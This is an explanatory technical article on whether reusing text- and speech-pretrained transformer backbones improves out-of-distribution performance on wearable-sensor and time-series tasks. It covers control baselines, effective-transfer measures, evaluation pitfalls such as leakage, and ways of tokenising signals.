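# Transferring text- and speech-pretrained backbones to sensor and time-series data: when pretraining improves out-of-distribution performance

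## What is transferred and what counts as a distribution shift

Language models and most recent speech models are transformers, neural networks that process sequences. They are trained on far more data than anyone has collected from accelerometers, heart monitors or electricity meters. Researchers have therefore tried to reuse them for such signals by copying their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adapting the network to the new data. Some researchers report clear gains, while others report none.

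Suppose a team is building a classifier that takes ten seconds of three-axis acceleration from a wrist-worn accelerometer and labels the activity, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The team has labelled recordings from a few dozen volunteers, all wearing the same watch, but its customers will be different people wearing a different watch. Before training, the team can set the initial weights at random or copy them from a text model, a speech model, or a signal-pretrained model, which is one already trained on a large collection of time series or sensor recordings.

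### Tokens, backbones and weights

Transformers process a sequence as a series of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in a signal, it may be one reading or a short run of readings. An input layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. A stack of transformer layers, called the backbone, then repeatedly updates each embedding using information from other positions in the sequence. An output layer converts the final embeddings into what the task requires, such as a probability for every possible next token or an activity label. The input and output layers usually have to change when the data change, but the backbone does not, so it is the part worth copying.

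*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines pretraining as optimising a network before it is fine-tuned and applied to another task. The source domain is the kind of data the network first trains on. Fine-tuning continues the training on data from the new task, usually a much smaller set. It can update every weight, or it can keep the backbone frozen and train only the new input and output layers. *LoRA* (2021) introduced an intermediate option, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and an addition of rank 8, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The baseline for all these options is training from scratch, in which the same architecture starts from random weights and trains on the same signal data.

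### Two pretraining objectives

Most text pretraining needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The autoregressive objective, which GPT-style models use, asks the network to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token and x with the subscript "<i" stands for everything earlier. The masked objective, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made standard for text, hides a random set of positions m and asks for the hidden tokens given all the visible ones:

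$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in m} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus m})$$

The notation follows *Enabling Autoregressive Models to Fill In Masked Tokens* (Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck, 2025). Training averages both losses over many sequences, and also averages the masked loss over many random choices of m. Each loss is zero when the network gives the correct token a probability of one, and grows as that probability falls.

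Suppose five tokens record a wrist that speeds up and slows down again: 3, 5, 7, 5, 3.

| Objective | Visible tokens | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3 | 5 |
| Autoregressive | 3, 5 | 7 |
| Autoregressive | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |
| Autoregressive | 3, 5, 7, 5 | 3 |
| Masked, positions 2 and 4 hidden | 3, –, 7, –, 3 | 5 and 5 |

At the fourth position, the autoregressive model has seen only rising values, so it could reasonably but wrongly predict 9. The masked model can interpolate because it sees the 7 on one side and the 3 on the other. However, it makes fewer predictions per sequence and predicts each hidden token independently. The autoregressive task is a small-scale version of forecasting, while the masked task resembles filling gaps in a recording. Which task better prepares a network for sensor work is an empirical question. *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and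 colleagues, 2024) reports that on text, masked models tend to do better at classification and autoregressive models at generation.

### Why text weights might help with numbers, and why they might not

The case for transferring language models to sensor data rests on the form of text rather than its vocabulary. Language contains repetition, trends, periodicity and dependencies between distant words, and Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* that next-word training gives a network internal mechanisms for following such patterns in any sequence. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) links forecasting to two tendencies of language models. They tend to repeat themselves, which helps them continue a periodic signal, and they favour simple rules, which many common trends follow. In exponential growth, for example,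 each value is a fixed multiple of the last.

A second argument is that text-pretrained weights make optimisation easier. Every training example yields a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example. If the gradients of different examples conflict, progress on one undoes progress on another. Roger and colleagues measured how well the gradients agreed across 32 held-out time series. Agreement was high from the first step with text weights, but with random weights it stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and only then did the loss begin to fall. They tested one model of 0.6 billion parameters on one collection of series with one way of making tokens, and they did not fully distinguish between the effects of what the network had learned from language and of having weights with favourable statistics.

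The argument is more direct for speech, since speech is itself a signal. Narain, Aldeneh and Ren (2025), in *Speech Foundation Models Generalize to Time Series Tasks from Wearable Sensor Data*, point out that speech and wearable recordings share periodic structure, characteristic short shapes, and information in the power of different frequency bands. The obstacle is the sampling rate, since their speech models expect 16,000 samples a second and their accelerometer data had 100.

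One objection to such transfer is that text consists of discrete symbols, while sensor readings are continuous. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) concluded that language knowledge is not essential for forecasting, filling gaps, detecting anomalies or classifying series, and that it lowered performance on many datasets and added considerable computation. It attributes the failure largely to "pseudo-alignment", a match between language and time series that is only apparent. Another objection is that the gain may come from the transformer architecture or the way the signal becomes tokens, both of which a network with random weights also has. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) does find an advantage for text weights, but notes that it could arise simply because the pretrained network has trained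 on more data in total.

### Which shifts matter for signals

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its data come from a different source than the training data, and the difference between the two is the distribution shift. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) defines this shift in terms of the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the signal and Y the label. A change counts as a shift only if it alters the process that generates the data, as a new wearer or sensor position does. Converting units or rescaling the readings doesn't count, because a preprocessing step can undo it. A benchmark can therefore look harder than it is when its test files merely use another scale.

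A new person is the mildest of the common shifts. People walk differently, but the watch, the protocol and the list of activities can stay the same. *BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 activity datasets from more than 300 people and compared several kinds of test using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false detections. Four representative methods averaged about 70 on accelerometer data when only the people were new. The best of 192 results on entirely new datasets was 61.31, although studies that train and test within one dataset report over 80. Holding out a few volunteers is therefore an OOD test, but an easier one than holding out whole datasets.

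A new device changes the readings even when the movement is the same. Alvarado, Quadri and colleagues (2022), in *A Case-Study on Variations Observed in Accelerometers Across Devices*, recorded the same actions with three devices and found the largest differences between devices with different sensitivity and sampling frequency. Sampling rate is a particular problem for transformers. The activity datasets that *HALO* (2026) compares range from 20 to 100 readings a second, so four seconds of walking may fill 80 or 400 time steps, and a network that counts position in time steps receives the same stride as two different patterns. Resampling to a common rate removes only that difference. Cai and colleagues resampled all recordings to 20 readings a second and normalised each window, but F1 was still only 56 when transferring from consumer to research devices and 51 in the other direction. These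 scores probably also reflect differences in people and protocol, since the two groups of devices were used in different studies.

Where the sensor sits on the body can matter more than either. Napoli and Borin trained a simple classifier to tell pairs of datasets apart and turned its accuracy into a score from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. Datasets collected in separate campaigns with the sensor in the same position scored 0.78 on average, while recordings of the same people with the same device in different positions scored 0.91. The first average covers only four pairs of datasets, and the score measures how easily datasets can be told apart, not how much accuracy a model loses between them. Still, the ordering agrees with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose transfers between trunk, arm and leg gave F1 scores of only 38 to 50, so data from a phone in a pocket are a poor substitute for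 wrist data.

A new dataset usually combines several of these changes with different labelling practices. In forecasting, the corresponding shift is to a new field, as when a model trained on electricity load has to forecast hospital admissions. A test is zero-shot if the model has trained on no examples from the test dataset.

The remaining shift is drift over time, which takes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the target does not. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives sensor replacement, recalibration and the seasons as causes. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, a still wrist may have meant sitting until the wearer begins to push a pram, after which it can also mean walking. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept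 Drift* (2025) calls these two forms temporal shift and concept drift, so the terms vary between papers. More recent data can reveal that the wearer now has a pram, but no choice of initial weights can.

### Forecasting and classification

Much of the evidence on text-pretrained weights concerns forecasting, but the watch team has a classification problem. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines classification as a function from a table of T time steps and D sensor channels to one of C labels. For example, ten seconds of three-axis data at 100 readings a second gives 3,000 input values for one label. Roger and colleagues' forecaster instead takes 512 past values and predicts up to 64 future ones.

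This difference affects how far forecasting results carry over to classification. A forecaster's training targets are the next readings, while a person has to supply every activity label. Forecasting also closely resembles the autoregressive objective used to train most text models, so some advantage from text pretraining is unsurprising. Assigning a label to a whole window is a different operation, so a forecasting result gives the watch team a reason to try text weights but little reason to expect a gain.

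### Three separate claims

"Pretraining helps" can mean that the network reaches a given accuracy sooner, that it ends up more accurate on in-distribution data, or that it ends up more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Each can happen without the others.

Speed is the easiest to show. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) 

compared the two starting points on image classification. Fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average to come close to its best accuracy and training from scratch took 19,531, a 17-fold difference, and on two of the datasets the final accuracies were similar. An accelerometer study, *Sedentary Behavior Classification for Wearable Sensors with a CNN-BiLSTM Model* (2026), followed the same pattern with weights from hip-worn sensors. On wrist data they gave a head start for about 10 epochs (passes through the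 training data), and by about epoch 20 the randomly initialised network had closed most of the gap. A chart that stops at epoch 5 would have shown a large benefit.

Riachi and colleagues found that the loss of their randomly initialised forecasters levelled off while the loss of those with text-pretrained weights kept falling, so no amount of extra training data appeared sufficient to close the gap. In such a case, effective transfer (the extra signal data or training steps a from-scratch model needs to reach the pretrained model's error) has no finite value. Their curves show validation loss in forecasting, which is evidence about training speed and final accuracy but doesn't settle whether pretraining improves OOD accuracy.

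For the third claim, let the gain on a dataset be the from-scratch network's error minus the pretrained network's error. The claim concerns whether the gain on OOD data is above zero, and whether it is larger or smaller than the gain on familiar data. A positive OOD gain may only reflect the gain on familiar data, because networks that do better on familiar data generally do better on shifted data too. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) corrects for this with "effective robustness", the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy that the trend among from-scratch models predicts from its accuracy on familiar data.

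They also explain why initial weights could matter under shift at all. For a simple linear classifier whose training inputs vary in only some directions, they prove that training ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies in directions in which the training data do not vary, and training leaves it unchanged. The initial weights therefore affect predictions only on inputs unlike anything in the training set. The watch team's volunteers all wore the same device, so the classifier's response to another device depends partly on its initial weights. If most of the volunteers who climbed stairs were young and quick, and the classifier learned to rely on vigour, pretraining would not be expected to correct that bias, because the training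 data still included a few slow climbers.

Results from image models, which are far from linear, were consistent with this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pretrained models on two altered versions of the ImageNet photo collection. On a new set of photographs much like the originals, the highest effective robustness was 1.80 percent. On sketches of the same objects, some of the models gained substantially.

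## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect of pretraining

A team that fine-tunes a text model on wrist-sensor recordings and reaches 85 percent accuracy has learned little about pretraining, because the rest of the model and the labelled data also affect the score. To measure what the pretrained weights contributed, the team has to train versions of the model without them and keep everything else the same.

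### Four controls

| Control | What differs from the pretrained version | What a win for the pretrained version shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture trained from scratch | Only the initial weights | The copied weights are a better starting point | Whether text matters, or whether any large pretraining set would do |
| Same architecture with random weights, frozen | The backbone weights, which stay random | The copied weights pass on more usable information than random ones | Whether the task needs a backbone at all |
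| Backbone removed | The input layer feeds the output layer directly | The backbone contributes something | Whether that comes from pretraining or from having more layers |
| Signal-pretrained backbone | The source domain | Text or speech is the better source | Whether architecture, size or amount of pretraining data explains the win |

Training the same architecture from scratch is the most direct control, but it can be a weak baseline. A network with hundreds of millions of weights may be far too large to train on data from a few dozen volunteers, and a small network trained from scratch might beat both the pretrained and the from-scratch versions of the large one. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) therefore also replaced the language model in three forecasters with a single transformer block or a single layer of attention (the operation by which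 a transformer combines information from different positions). These replacements started from random weights and were trained with the rest of the forecaster. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* added a version with little more than a linear layer in place of the backbone.

The results of Roger and colleagues illustrate why random weights should not be the only baseline. They scored forecasts with CRPS, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of probable values, where lower is better. After 128 training steps, their best text-pretrained model had a CRPS of 20.1 when forecasting one step ahead, and the same set-up with random weights had 154.5. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had 11.9, and the signal-pretrained model Chronos-2 had 10.9. The text weights were much better than random ones at that point, but a practitioner would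 still have chosen ARIMA over the text-pretrained model.

### Why frozen random weights are a weak control

In each transformer layer, attention computes a weighted average over positions for every token, and the layer adds a transformed version of that average to the token's embedding. With random weights, these averages don't follow any pattern in the signal. A 12-layer network repeats this 12 times, with further random transformations in between, and the output layer then has to recover the wrist's movement from the result. The output layer is often a single matrix, so it can undo only part of this scrambling, which removing the backbone avoids.

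A frozen random backbone can therefore be worse than none. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that it gave a higher mean absolute error than no backbone on all 17 of their test datasets. On one dataset, the error was 0.432 without a backbone, 0.445 with frozen text weights and 0.460 with frozen random weights, so the text weights did better than the random ones but worse than no backbone.

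The control is more informative when the pretrained model fails to beat it. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* trained only the layer normalisation, the small rescaling steps between layers, in its randomly initialised control. If a text-pretrained backbone cannot beat a control this restricted, it is probably contributing very little on that dataset.

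Freezing also makes sense for testing how good a backbone's fixed output is. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven frozen signal-pretrained models with frozen random versions of the same architectures, using identical processing before and after the backbone. It drew five sets of random weights for each model, which guards against one unusually good or bad draw.

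*Context-Alignment* (2025) used a graded version of the control, replacing a growing share of the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, with random numbers. Forecasting error rose with the share replaced, until the paper's method performed as poorly as two earlier methods. The paper attributes this to a loss of contextual understanding. But randomizing some weights also disrupts the computation done by the rest, so the rise in error reflects both this disruption and the loss of pretrained knowledge.

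### When the input and output layers do the work

The new input and output layers can be large enough to fit a small dataset by themselves. Suppose the watch team cuts each ten-second window into 20 tokens of half a second. At 100 readings a second on three axes, each token holds 150 values. With 768-number embeddings, the input layer has 150 × 768 = 115,200 weights. An output layer that reads all 20 embeddings and scores six activities has another 20 × 768 × 6 = 92,160. With 3,000 labelled windows, the two layers have about 69 trainable weights per window, even if the backbone is frozen.

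Transformer layers add to the embeddings instead of replacing them, so much of the input reaches the output layer whatever the backbone does. The model may then score about the same with a pretrained backbone, a random one or none. The team could conclude that pretraining is useless when it has shown only that this dataset was too small or too easy to need a backbone. Averaging the 20 embeddings before the output layer would reduce that layer to 4,608 weights. Repeating the comparison with 10, 20 and 40 volunteers would show whether the three scores diverge as the data grow.

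In one case in Roger and colleagues' results, the choice of test hid the backbone's effect. When they trained only the input and output layers, the one-step error after 128 training steps was 59.6 with the text-pretrained backbone and 111.6 with random weights. On 64-step forecasts, the errors were almost identical, at 141.5 with pretrained weights and 141.3 with random weights. When they trained every weight, the 64-step errors were 119.0 and 168.9 respectively, so pretraining could affect long forecasts too. All the 64-step forecasts were poor at this early stage of training, which limits what one can conclude from them.

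### Effective transfer

Error scores are hard to compare across studies, so some researchers convert the benefit of pretraining into an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They measured effective transfer in characters of Python, always comparing models of the same size. If D(ℓ) is the amount of target data a model needs to reach a loss ℓ, then

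$$D_T(\ell) = D_{\text{scratch}}(\ell) - D_{\text{pretrained}}(\ell)$$

The same comparison also gives a ratio, D_scratch(ℓ) / D_pretrained(ℓ). In the paper's example, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python. The effective transfer, D_scratch(ℓ) − D_pretrained(ℓ), was about 1,000 times that amount, or roughly 300 million characters. The ratio is therefore (300,000,000 + 300,000) / 300,000, or about 1,001.

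Papers use D_T for both a difference and a ratio. Riachi and colleagues define it as a difference. Roger and colleagues give the same definition in an appendix, but the 6.8 they report for full fine-tuning is a ratio of training steps. If their pretrained model reached a given error at step 100, the randomly initialised one would reach it at about step 680. The difference would be 580 steps, or 74,240 windows at 128 windows per step.

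The ratio of the data needed from scratch to the data needed with pretraining, for the same performance, also depends on the size of the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues found that, while target data were scarce, effective transfer, which is the difference between those two amounts, grew only as the 0.18th power of the fine-tuning set's size. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raised the difference by a factor of about 1.5 but cut the ratio by a factor of about 6.6, so the same weights could be reported as giving a 1,000-fold or a 150-fold reduction in data.

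Studies also differ in whether they measure data or training. Hernandez and colleagues trained a separate model to its best point on each size of dataset, so their figure measures how much more data a team would have to collect without pretraining. Riachi and colleagues and Roger and colleagues read the figure off the curve of a training run, which measures how much training a model needs. These quantities differ when a network passes over the same data many times. If the watch team's from-scratch model needs seven times as many steps, the team may need only another afternoon of computing and no extra volunteers.

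Effective transfer can be negative. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues' smallest models did better from scratch than after pretraining. They called this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights unable to adapt well. But they used settings tuned for training from scratch on text, and did not investigate whether better tuning would remove the effect.

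All of these figures are for familiar data. The team could instead set the target loss on recordings from a new watch. But the from-scratch model might never reach that target, even with data from more volunteers wearing the old watch, in which case the effective transfer would again have no finite value.

### Measuring performance under shift

Three numbers describe how a model copes with a shift. They are its error on the shifted data, its drop (the error on shifted data minus the error on familiar data), and the difference between the drops of two models. The last of these is also the change in the gain (from-scratch error minus pretrained error):

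$$\text{drop}_{\text{scratch}} - \text{drop}_{\text{pretrained}} = \text{gain}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{gain}_{\text{familiar}}$$

A smaller drop is easily mistaken for robustness. These invented figures give the percentage of windows that two classifiers mislabel:

| | Same watch | New watch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Pretrained | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Gain from pretraining | −10 | −5 | 5 |

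The pretrained model does worse than the from-scratch model on both watches. It loses 10 points on the new watch and the from-scratch model loses 15, so a paper could report that pretraining reduces the drop by a third. But the pretrained model's drop is smaller only because it was worse to begin with. A smaller drop is not enough to show that pretraining helps, since a classifier that guessed at random would have no drop.

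Whether the advantage of pretraining grows under shift can also depend on whether the gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose instead that the from-scratch error rises from 10 to 20 percent and the pretrained error from 5 to 12 percent. The gain grows from 5 to 8 percentage points, but it shrinks from 50 to 40 percent of the from-scratch error. A study should therefore report all four errors.

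The choice of in-distribution score also needs care. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collects ten time-series datasets for testing OOD performance. In one synthetic dataset, every signal has a low-frequency and a high-frequency component. The low-frequency component matches the label 85 percent of the time in the training data but only 10 percent in the test data, while the high-frequency component matches it 75 percent of the time in both. A model that relies on the low frequency therefore drops 75 points, from 85 percent accuracy to 10. The best rule that holds in both training and test data is 75 percent accurate, so a model could be expected to recover at most 65 of those points.

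WOODS therefore obtains the familiar score for these datasets by training another model on all the data sources, including the test source, and scoring it on that source. This estimates what is achievable there, and in the synthetic example the gap falls to about 65 points. The watch team could do the same if it had some labelled recordings from the new watch. Without them, it cannot tell whether a model fails because the device is unfamiliar or because its readings are harder to classify.

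### Counting datasets and people instead of windows

One of the WOODS datasets, HHAR, contains activity recordings from three phones and two watches. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues held out each device in turn and trained on the other four.

| Test device | Accuracy, device held out | Accuracy, device also in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus 4 phone | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Galaxy S3 phone | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Galaxy S3 Mini phone | 92.5 | 98.7 |
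| LG watch | 71.3 | 90.1 |
| Samsung Gear watch | 62.2 | 80.6 |

The averages, 84.4 and 93.4, are not representative of any of the five devices. Holding out only the Nexus 4 would have shown almost no shift, and holding out only a watch would have shown a severe one. Although the dataset has 13,674 windows, it provides only five observations, one per device, for a claim about new devices.

Results from five devices support only modest conclusions. If pretraining made no difference and the pretrained model had an independent, even chance of winning on each device, it would win on all five about 3 percent of the time and on at least four about 19 percent of the time. With three held-out datasets, it would win on all three one time in eight.

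Held-out groups can also differ in ways their labels don't indicate. In a WOODS sleep dataset that holds out recording machines, accuracy was 40 percent on Machine C and 62 to 73 percent on the other four. Machine C's five participants had an average age of 73, while the averages for the other machines were between 26 and 37. The lower accuracy may be due to age as much as equipment.

The same caution applies to windows from one person, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. That sleep dataset has 40,390 windows from 41 sleepers, about 985 each. If the correlation between windows from the same person were 0.1 (an invented value), the usual correction would divide the number of windows by 1 + 984 × 0.1, making the whole set equivalent to about 400 independent windows. Averaging the score within each person and then comparing the models person by person avoids most of the false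 precision that comes from treating windows as independent. Roger and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out windows from the collection they trained on, so their results concern new windows from familiar sources.

Repeating a run with several random seeds tests only whether the result would recur if someone trained the model again on the same data. Even ten seeds on a single held-out watch would not show whether the result holds on other watches. WOODS repeats each search three times, Riachi and colleagues used three seeds, and Roger and colleagues used one.

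### Equal tuning and honest model selection

If accuracy varies between training settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 settings will be about 1.9 points above the average one. A team that tries 20 settings for its pretrained model and one for the from-scratch control can therefore report a gain of almost two points even if pretraining has no effect.

Models given equal tuning budgets can still use different settings, since a learning rate that suits fine-tuning may be too low for random weights. Riachi and colleagues ran the same sweep from text-pretrained and random weights, over three learning rates, two batch sizes, three weight-decay strengths and four warm-up lengths. The text-pretrained weights gave the lower loss with most settings. WOODS tries 20 random configurations for every algorithm and held-out group.

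The team must then choose among those configurations without looking at the test data. WOODS compares selection on held-back data from the training sources with selection that uses the test source. Ordinary training averaged 66.4 percent on five real datasets under the first rule and 68.3 percent under the second. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the 1.2 points by which the best specialised algorithm beat ordinary training under the first rule. On the synthetic frequency dataset, one algorithm scored 10 percent under the first rule and 59 percent under the second. A gain of a point or two from pretraining therefore means little unless the paper explains how both models were selected.

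### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. With sensor recordings, it often comes from splitting windows at random. Ten minutes of one person's walking gives 60 ten-second windows, and a random split that keeps a fifth for testing would put about 48 of them in the training set and 12 in the test set. The classifier can then do well by recognising that person's gait. Overlapping windows make this worse, because some readings appear in both sets. Such a test overstates accuracy on new people, and it can hide a difference between pretrained and from-scratch models by pushing both towards the maximum score.

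The remedy is to assign people to the training, validation and test sets before cutting the recordings into windows. In the WOODS brain-recording and sign-language datasets, each source contains different people, so no one appears in both the training and test sources. For HHAR, WOODS describes a split by device only. If a volunteer recorded with several devices, that person's gait would be on both sides of the split, and the table above would overstate accuracy for a new person with a new device. The familiar scores in WOODS come from models trained on all sources. If those models' validation windows come from the same people as their training windows, the gap between familiar and shifted data will look larger than it is.

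Pretraining can cause another kind of leakage. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, in which the inputs contain information from after the forecast is made, from parametric leakage, in which the pretraining data contain the outcomes being tested. A language model's pretraining data may include a benchmark published on the web. The from-scratch control has not been trained on those data, so parametric leakage appears as a gain from pretraining.

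Hernandez and colleagues worried that Python code in their text corpus, rather than transfer, explained their results. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text models did about as well on Python as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the corpus. They then added that amount of Python to the corpus and measured the effective amount, meaning how much Python a from-scratch model would need to perform as well. If the corpus had already contained 0.3 percent, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The test rules out 0.3 percent of Python in the original corpus, but not a smaller amount. Each added character was equivalent to about 3.5 characters of from-scratch training, so at that rate less than 0.1 percent could have produced the original result.

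The safest test data are recordings that were unpublished when the source model was trained, such as the watch team's own. Public activity datasets may have been in the pretraining data, especially if the model was pretrained on signals, so a team should check the list of pretraining datasets before calling a test on them zero-shot.

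## Turning a signal into tokens

Before a backbone can process a wrist recording, the team has to decide what one token represents. The main methods turn the 3,000 readings in its ten-second window into between 20 and about 12,000 tokens, and each discards different information. The choice also affects any test of pretraining, because changing the tokeniser can change which starting weights give the lower error.

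| Route | Tokens per window | What it keeps | What it loses or puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin per reading | 3,000 | The timing and approximate size of every reading | Absolute level, and readings beyond the last bin |
| Patches with a learned projection | 20 | All readings, unrounded | Reuse at other sampling rates or with other channels |
| One codebook entry per patch | 20 | The nearest standard shape | Detail that no entry represents |
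| Numbers written as text | About 12,000 | The chosen digits, plus units and notes | Room in the context window |

Each patch here covers half a second of all three axes. The text figure assumes four tokens per reading, one for each of three digits and one for a separator.

### Scaling and binning each value

Binning converts a continuous signal into tokens from a finite vocabulary in two steps. It first rescales the series, so that electricity load in megawatts and acceleration in g cover similar ranges. It then divides the range into intervals and replaces each reading with the number of the interval it falls in.

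Roger and colleagues subtract the mean μ of the context window, divide by its standard deviation σ, and use 1,024 equal bins between −5 and 5. Each bin is therefore 10 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0098 standard deviations wide:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad b_t = \left\lfloor \frac{\tilde{x}_t + 5}{10/1024} \right\rfloor$$

The series 3, 5, 7, 5, 3 has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.497. With bins numbered from 0, its tokens are 402, 539, 676, 539 and 402. To turn a token back into a reading, the model takes the centre of that token's bin and reverses the scaling.

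| Reading | Scaled value | Bin | Bin centre | Restored reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.0690 | 402 | −1.0693 | 2.9996 |
| 5 | 0.2673 | 539 | 0.2686 | 5.0019 |
| 7 | 1.6036 | 676 | 1.6064 | 7.0043 |

Rounding can change a reading by at most half a bin, which is 0.0049 standard deviations or 0.0073 in the original units. With 512 bins, the maximum error doubles.

Readings outside the range are a bigger problem. If the next reading is 13, its scaled value is 5.61, so it goes into the last bin and is decoded as 12.08. The error of 0.92 is more than 100 times the largest rounding error, and a reading of 20 would get the same token. This can happen when the mean and standard deviation are computed from a calm stretch before a jolt, or from training volunteers who move less vigorously than a new wearer.

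Scaling every window by its own statistics avoids most of this clipping but removes information about intensity. The series 6, 10, 14, 10, 6 produces the same five tokens as 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, so a gentle arm swing and one twice as strong look identical. Scaling each axis separately also removes the average pull of gravity along that axis, a cue that helps distinguish lying from standing. But the same scaling cancels a constant offset or gain between two watches, which is useful when the new device differs only in calibration.

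A signal can be scaled without losing its level. *Time Series as Language* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) stores two scale statistics for each series as extra tokens, eight per statistic, because absolute size often matters in classification. For the watch, this would add 48 tokens per window.

Binning also turns an ordered quantity into unordered labels. The network has no built-in information that bin 402 is next to bin 403, and the usual next-token loss penalises a miss by one bin as heavily as a miss by 500. Roger and colleagues therefore trained on the quantiles of the predicted distribution, which accounts for the bins' order.

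For a high-rate, multichannel sensor, the main drawback is sequence length. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so 3,000 tokens require 9 million comparisons, against 400 for 20 tokens. Each token also covers only one axis, so the backbone has to infer that three readings in separate tokens belong to the same instant.

### Grouping values into patches

A patch is a short run of consecutive readings. The input layer multiplies the patch by a learned matrix, called the projection, to produce an embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers is large enough to hold all 150 values in a half-second patch, so the projection doesn't have to round them. A single token can also represent how readings on the three axes change together.

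The projection matrix is tied to one recording set-up. A patch of 50 time steps lasts half a second on this watch, but 2.5 seconds on one that takes 20 readings a second. A watch that adds a three-axis gyroscope needs a matrix with twice as many inputs. Giving each channel its own patches and using one projection for all of them lets the model accept any number of channels. However, the watch window then takes 60 tokens instead of 20, and no token combines readings from different axes.

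Patches are also unfamiliar inputs to a text-pretrained backbone. The projection that embeds them has no counterpart in the language model, so it must learn to produce embeddings that the copied layers can use.

### Learning a codebook

Vector quantisation combines patches with a finite vocabulary. An encoder network turns each patch into a vector z, and the tokeniser looks for the closest entry in a learned list of vectors e₁ to e_K, called the codebook:

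$$k^{*} = \arg\min_{k} \lVert z - e_k \rVert^2$$

The index k* is the token. A decoder then reconstructs the patch from the chosen entry, and training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training usually passes the gradient straight through that step. Training needs no activity labels, so the codebook can be fitted on unlabelled recordings.

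Turning a signal into tokens can compress it severely. *Cross-Domain Pre-training with Language Models for Transferable Time Series Representations* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cuts 12-lead heart recordings into patches of 40 time steps and gives each patch one of 512 codes, so a 9-bit token replaces 480 readings. *ActivityNarrated* (Ray, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses data from body-worn motion sensors further, using one of 128 codes to represent two seconds of nine-channel data, or about 540 values.

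More codes do not necessarily help. When Cheng and colleagues went from 128 to 512 codes, accuracy rose from 93.0 to 93.4 percent on activity data and from 41.9 to 43.8 percent on heart recordings, but fell from 86.6 to 85.4 percent on sleep recordings. The share of codes in use fell from nearly all to 74 percent for activity, 59 percent for heart and 28 percent for sleep. For the heart recordings, patch length mattered more than the number of codes. Accuracy was 40.6 percent with patches of 20 time steps, 42.9 percent with 40 and 38.2 percent with 100. These tests used held-out data from the same datasets as the training data.

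Ray and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to new people. The team measured how much code use differs between groups of recordings, with zero meaning identical use.

| Codes | Reconstruction error, new people | Difference in code use, new people | Difference in code use, new people and sensor positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.118 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.082 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 512 | 0.076 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

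With 512 codes, the tokeniser reproduces the signal slightly better, but it assigns noticeably different codes to different people's signals. Choosing the codebook with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore make transfer harder. Similar code use across people isn't a sufficient goal either, since a codebook with a single entry would show no difference between people but carry no information.

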